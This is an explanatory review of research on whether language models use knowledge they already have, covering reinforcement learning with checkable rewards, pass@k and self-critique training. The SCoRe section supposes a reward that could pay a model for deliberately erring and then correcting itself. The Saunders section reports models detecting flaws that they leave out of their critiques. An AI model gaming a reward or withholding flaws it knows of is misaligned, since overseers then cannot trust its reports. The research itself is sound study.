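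### Do models already have the skills?

Many of the best-known reasoning models learned largely through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which is outcome supervision on problems where a program can check the answer. The reward doesn't indicate which fact a model overlooked. But if the car comes up in a few attempts out of a hundred and those attempts succeed, training makes such attempts more common.

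Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that this is mostly what such training does. A *base model* has had only the first stage of training, on ordinary text. The researchers compared nine base models with versions trained to think, and built a hybrid of each pair:

1. They sorted the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning, such as carrying out a calculation, using patterns in its internal activity.
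2. For each kind, they found a change to the base model's internal activity that made it reason in that way.
3. The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activity determined which change to apply.

If the hybrid performs like the thinking model, the base model probably had the skills and lacked only the ability to tell when to use them. For the largest model trained by reinforcement learning, the base model solved 69.5% of school word problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the thinking model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the difference between the other two. The average recovery over four such models and three sets of problems was 76%, although the researchers changed the activity at only 5 to 12% of tokens. Applying randomly chosen kinds of reasoning recovered much less.

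The method worked poorly for models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions. The paper gives their average as 11%, but its figures for the four models average about 8%. The 11% figure seems to include a fifth model that also had reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches new skills, while reinforcement learning mainly teaches when to use skills the model already has.

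The evidence for reinforcement learning is fairly strong, but the hybrid relies heavily on the thinking model. It consults that model whenever the two models disagree, and the changes to the base model were chosen to make it predict the thinking model's words. Even so, on harder mathematics the two largest hybrids recovered only 49 to 60% of the difference between the base and thinking models. All the tests were mathematical, and "when" here means when to use a kind of reasoning, such as rechecking a sum. Learning that is different from learning when to think about a particular fact, such as where the car is.

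Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, studied a wider range of problems. They had GPT-4.1 label 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal, in about 192,000 pieces of model reasoning and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The models used nearly every element, but often at the wrong time. Successful reasoning about algorithms and diagnoses tended to begin by picking out the relevant features and constraints. The models more often started building a solution immediately, much as when they start from the 50 metres.

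When a problem had no clear method or checkable answer, people paid more attention to their goals and to the limits of their own knowledge, while models paid less and also checked their work much less. Training on checkable answers could explain the models' behavior, as the researchers suggest, but they did not compare the same models before and after training.

They then added the pattern of successful reasoning for each type of problem to the prompt as instructions. The five strongest models improved by 9.7 percentage points on problems without a clear structure, while the five weakest became slightly worse overall. The researchers take the gains as evidence that capable models have abilities they don't use unless guided. If so, this would be a hint gap for ways of reasoning instead of facts.

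The size of that gap is doubtful, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions and also the reference answers for questions without a checkable answer, so some of the improvement may come from answers that resemble Claude's more closely. On decision problems, the type closest to choosing between walking and driving, the instructions lowered accuracy by an average of 5.1 points across all 15 models and didn't help the strongest.

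### New ability or better odds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a long dispute by giving models many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a particular problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

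$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises this to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will never solve more than one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that a base model solved had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The researchers conclude that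 current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't add new ones.

Other papers disagree. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that the model learned to solve some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve others that the base model had solved. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when some problems become newly solvable. The paper attributes the losses to overtraining. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can combine simple skills into solutions the base model lacked. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the question unresolved.

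Not all the new evidence is strong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that such training "sharpens" a model without expanding what it can do, and calls this result decisive. Training raised one model's single-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores would fit 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, in which case the loss is a single problem.

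The pessimistic view in this dispute is fairly good news for inert knowledge. A model that takes the car into account in 5% of attempts already has the ability it needs, but it has to do so nearly every time, because the person who asks will usually read only one answer. Both sides agree that reinforcement learning can produce that kind of improvement on the problems it rewards. It is unclear whether training on mathematics also helps with questions like the car wash one, and pass@k on mathematics problems doesn't measure that.

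Uesato and colleagues expected outcome supervision to suit mathematics unusually well, because bad reasoning rarely produces the right number. It suits everyday problems less well when there are only two options, such as walking and driving, since a model can often pick the right one despite bad reasoning. Training on these problems would therefore need to include some cases where driving is wrong, as in hint distillation.

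### Everyday facts and missing conditions

Some studies apply this training to factual questions. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly improved recall even in reasoning models. It concludes that training on mathematics and code hadn't fully taught these models to reason their way to a fact, and it then trains a model on trivia questions. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) trained a model on questions about rare facts and found that it could then recall common facts it had previously failed to produce. Since the training questions didn't include those common facts, the model must have become better at retrieving what it already stored.

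That is encouraging for recall, but every question still asks for the fact it tests.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) comes closest to a before-and-after measure of noticing. It used OpenAI's o3-mini to make ordinary mathematics problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary condition. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1, and the solver has to identify it from the average of the rest. Without the condition that the list starts with 1, many answers are possible. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

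The researchers trained four models on about 40,000 answerable problems. Training cut how often the models admitted they couldn't answer, in some cases by more than 80%. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which they rewarded only the response "I don't know." The table shows how often two of the models gave that response to unanswerable questions.

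| Model and questions | After standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, altered mathematics problems | 2% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, altered mathematics problems | 0% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, factual questions | 1% | 70% |

The standard result makes sense, because a model trained only on complete problems gets no reward for checking whether something is missing. Including a small number of incomplete problems changed the result in three of the four models. The fourth, a small mathematics model, hardly improved on the mathematical questions. Accuracy on answerable mathematical questions usually fell by a few points, and by up to 10 on one small test.

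This is better evidence about noticing than most reasoning tests provide, but every prompt gave the model a general hint by telling it to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The improvement on factual questions is also hard to interpret because all the answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored just as well. Finally, deleting a condition leaves a gap in the text, while the car wash question has no such gap and the model has to supply the requirement from what it knows.

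None of these studies measured whether training made a model better at noticing such requirements, but the materials for a first test exist. Venhoff and colleagues used models whose weights are public from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Researchers could give each pair of models the matched scenarios that Li and colleagues wrote for *The Model Says Walk*, and read the probabilities of the two options directly, since base models' written answers are often messy. Selectivity should be higher after training if practice at mathematics teaches a general habit of checking what a goal requires, but should stay the same or fall if that practice mainly teaches models to go ahead with the numbers they are given.

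## Training a model to criticise its own answers

After a model answers, a second prompt can also ask what the answer overlooks, and the model revises the answer if it finds anything. This *self-critique* bears directly on inert knowledge because it turns an unprompted task into a prompted one. The question works as a hint, but nobody has to know what is missing to ask it. When a model that has recommended walking to the car wash looks for faults in that advice, it might realise that the car needs to be there, just as a model that writes an insecure login page may find the vulnerability when someone asks about security.

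Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give an example in which the task is to summarise a story's setting. The narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The cycle then has three steps:

1. The answer describes a medieval kingdom with a good and active king.
2. The critique objects that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.
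3. The revision places the kingdom in the video game Minecraft and keeps the rest.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not report

Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained models on human examples of each step and also to judge whether an answer had a flaw. Most of their best model's critiques were about something a summary had left out. Reviewers who saw the critiques found 45% of the flaws that other people had deliberately hidden in summaries, compared with 27% for reviewers who didn't see them.

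The researchers then tested whether a model's critiques include every flaw it can detect. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. One used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to have a flaw. The other used its written critiques, after a person or an answer key had decided which were valid. If choosing by the estimates yields better answers than choosing by the critiques, the model seems to detect flaws that it leaves out of its critiques.

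This happened with summaries and logic puzzles, but the reverse happened with addition and reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap was about as wide in large models as in small ones. But some of that gap may not be unreported knowledge. Saunders and colleagues suggest a model could recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often flawed, without knowing what is wrong with a particular one.

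### When a second look does harm

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside feedback. After two rounds, accuracy had fallen for every model on every test. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school word problems, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in the multiple-choice questions often looked relevant, and the request for a review may have pushed GPT-3.5 towards switching to a different option.

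Earlier studies had reported large gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the everyday questions. Guessing could explain most of the gain, because each question has only five options. A model that tried a new option at random in each of two revisions, and stopped when it was right, would fix half its errors and reach about 88%.

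Another reported success was on a writing task with set constraints, where revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. The gain came from the review prompt, which explained the task better than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic behind such losses. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

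$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

For Llama 3.1 8B on school word problems, $a$ was 0.174, $r$ was 0.350 and $h$ was 0.191, so

$$\Delta = 0.826 \times 0.350 - 0.174 \times 0.191 \approx 0.26.$$

The gain of 26 percentage points is large, but the first score is surprisingly low for this model, so the setup of the first attempt may explain part of the gain. A model that corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, but started at 90%, would lose about 14 points because it would have far more right answers to spoil. At these rates, revision helps only if fewer than about 65% of the first answers are right.

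False alarms therefore do the most harm to good models. Across the 29 open models Zhang tested, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on word problems. Revising selectively may avoid some of this harm. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the reading questions fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it always revised, but rose to 86.0% when a classifier used the first answer to decide whether to revise. Zhang calls this result exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that the classifier was trained and tested on different questions.

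Newer models are better at correcting their own answers without help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on every benchmark when results are pooled across five models. The largest and most consistent gains were on logic puzzles where the model must find a set of true and false values that satisfies a list of conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on these rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. Revision made a right answer wrong in at most 2.1% of the puzzles, compared with up to 13.25% of problems on two harder tests of reasoning and expert knowledge.

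The puzzles are easier to review because the prompt states every condition, and a model can check its answer against each one. The car wash question doesn't state its condition, so the reviewer has to think of it first.

### The same error in the user's message

A failed review could mean that the model doesn't know better, or that it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates the two by placing an identical error in different parts of a conversation. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's own reply already contains "The answer is 3." The model then continues from there. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies to it. If $P_{\text{own}}$ and $P_{\text{user}}$ are the rates at which the model ends with the right answer, the *blind spot* is

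$$1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}.$$

Tsui tested 14 open non-thinking models on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school word problems with a planted mistake, and 448 harder mathematics problems with real language-model mistakes. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. In a third version, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own reply. The table shows the average share of correct final answers.

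| Questions | Error in the model's reply | Error in the user's message | Model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School word problems | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It contains no information about what the error is, so it is a fairly pure hint, and it produced a hint gap of 0.61 on the word problems. But it suggests that the answer is wrong, which is always true in this benchmark. About half the trivial questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a model could get them right just by switching its answer. Switching wouldn't work on the word problems, so the result there is more convincing. Because the benchmark contains no correct answers, it can't show how many of them a model would change to wrong ones after "Wait".

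The comparison also changes more than whose error it is, because a model is expected to reply to a user's wrong statement but can naturally stop after giving its own answer. The blind spot may therefore partly measure the difference between reviewing an answer on request and reviewing it unprompted, which makes it more relevant to inert knowledge.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People write and prefer polished answers, so the data contains few answers that go wrong and then recover. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the typical response contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets of responses from reasoning models, the typical response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek V3's score from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart,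 DeepSeek R1.

An experiment by Tsui supports this explanation. After fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, nearly all from outside mathematics, Tsui found that the blind spot had shrunk by 76%. Part of the reduction came from the model correcting fewer of the user's errors, down from 65% to 56% on the word problems. Most of it was real improvement, since the model corrected 36% of its own errors on those problems, up from 2%.

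### Does the critic share the writer's blind spots?

If a model overlooks something while writing, the same weights may overlook it again while reviewing. Planted errors can't show whether this happens, because the model might never have made them. Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as the user's errors. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of these cases.

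This is much less encouraging than the results on planted errors. Some of the problems came from mathematics olympiads, and the models may have been unable to solve them. With the hardest problems excluded, three models corrected 10.5 to 12.5% of their errors in one of the collections. Changing who seems to have made the error therefore helps only a little with real mistakes, although a different prompt might correct more.

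Several copies of a model don't necessarily make a better critic either. Huang and colleagues had three copies of ChatGPT debate their answers to school word problems for two rounds. The debate used nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The extra responses therefore helped more as independent attempts than as criticism. This doesn't prove that the debaters shared blind spots, because the voters were copies of the same model too.

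Hidden requirements make reviewing harder because the reviewer rereads the same question about a distance of 50 metres, now followed by an argument for walking. If the model lacks knowledge of what a car wash does, it needs outside information. If it has that knowledge but keeps focusing on the distance, a review question about the purpose of the trip may be enough.

### Rewarding improvement between two attempts

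Training could make a model's reviews more accurate. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model got 52.6% of mathematics problems right on its first attempt, but only 41.4% after it was told to correct any error. They first fine-tuned it on its own successful corrections, but its second attempts were still far worse than its first. Fine-tuning it on its wrong answers paired with right ones made its second attempts 1.8 points more accurate than its first. When they added pairs in which both answers were right, none of the model's answers changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, between attempts.

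Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar problem. A model can earn full reward by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it, so it never learns to correct anything. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, discourages this in two stages:

1. Reward only the second attempt, while keeping the first attempts close to those of the original model. The model then has to learn to improve on answers that still contain its usual mistakes.
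2. Reward both attempts, with a bonus for improvement between them.

If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one and −2 for making a right one wrong. In principle this could reward a model for making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it, because that earns 3 over both attempts and being right twice earns 2. The mathematics results show no sign of this, since first attempts also improved.

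The table gives results for mathematics and for programming, where the model was Gemini 1.0 Pro. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Task and model | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Mathematics, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Programming, original | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
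| Programming, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In mathematics, the change in score between attempts went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers, so the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. In programming, it also learned to find more errors. Both stages seem to matter, because the gain in mathematics fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

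Learning to correct answers on request gave the model no advantage on its first attempts, which are better evidence of spontaneous application because they come before the request. SCoRe got 60.0% of the mathematics problems right on the first attempt, slightly less than the 61.8% for a comparison model that Kumar and colleagues trained only to answer once.

### Learning from critiques of flawed answers

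*Critique fine-tuning* uses critiques only in training. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, took 50,000 questions with unreliable answers from the web and had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. They then trained models to produce the critique $c$ from the question $x$ and the answer $y$:

$$\max_\theta\; \log P_\theta(c \mid x, y).$$

At test time the model only answers the question. The idea is similar to asking students to explain solutions to themselves, although here GPT-4o supplies the explanation. The table shows the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests.

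| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8 |
| Imitating the web answers | 35.1 |
| Imitating web answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o | 57.1 |
| Short critiques by GPT-4o | 55.2 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o mini | 52.0 |
| Critiques of the model's own answers | 55.1 |

The last three rows are controls. Neither length nor the source of the answers explains much of the benefit. Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o mini still beat imitation of GPT-4o, so the benefit can't come only from a stronger teacher. In a sample of 50 critiques, about 20% contained mistakes. On two other models, critique fine-tuning beat the best imitation training by 3.5 and 10.4 points.

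The trained model gained nothing from criticising itself. On one test it scored 78.8% when it answered directly and 77.9% when it reviewed each answer and tried again up to eight times, with the same randomness setting. One problem was to count the possible pairings of a bowl and a glass, given four of each. The model correctly answered 16, then rejected its answer because of an assumption about colours that it hadn't made. In another attempt it answered 1 and approved that answer.

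*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training on critiques of solutions to a single problem raised the same model's score from 32.2% to 42.2%, while training it to imitate solutions to one problem lowered the score to 22.9%. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so the critiques probably brought out ability that the model already had. But *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports that the original short critiques made a model that reasons at length worse, and that critiques from DeepSeek R1 worked better.

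Other projects reward good criticism instead of training the model to imitate it. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewards a model for correctly judging whether a solution is right. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics to help another model. On a small model, critics trained with reinforcement learning beat fine-tuned critics by an average of 7.1 points across three sets of problems. On one set, fine-tuned critics could lower the other model's accuracy.

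### Critique that nobody requests

In most of these experiments, someone asks the model to review its answer. A developer could attach the same request to every answer, so users would not need to know what is missing. That might be a good product decision, but it would not make the model better at noticing omissions without being asked.

Critique fine-tuning comes closer to spontaneous use because the models are tested without being asked for a review. Wang and colleagues' models gave better first answers, but the scores don't show whether the models had started to check their work. Reasoning models clearly start their own checks. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, followed an error on Tsui's trivial questions with "Wait" 86% of the time.

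*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) directly trains a model to criticise each step of its own solutions. A stronger model, such as GPT-5, comments on each step of the learner's solutions and marks it right or wrong, and the learner is trained to write both the steps and the comments. Reinforcement learning then improves both together. The trained model criticises itself without being asked, but, as with process supervision, checking the steps it wrote may not reveal one that it left out.

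The strongest models may need a different kind of review, because most of their remaining errors on Li and colleagues' matched scenarios were over-application, meaning that they acted on a requirement that did not exist. Asking such a model what its answer overlooks would prevent few errors and might lead it to invent another requirement. It would do better to check whether the requirement it acted on is real. For example, it could check whether someone who only wants a car wash gift card has to bring the car.
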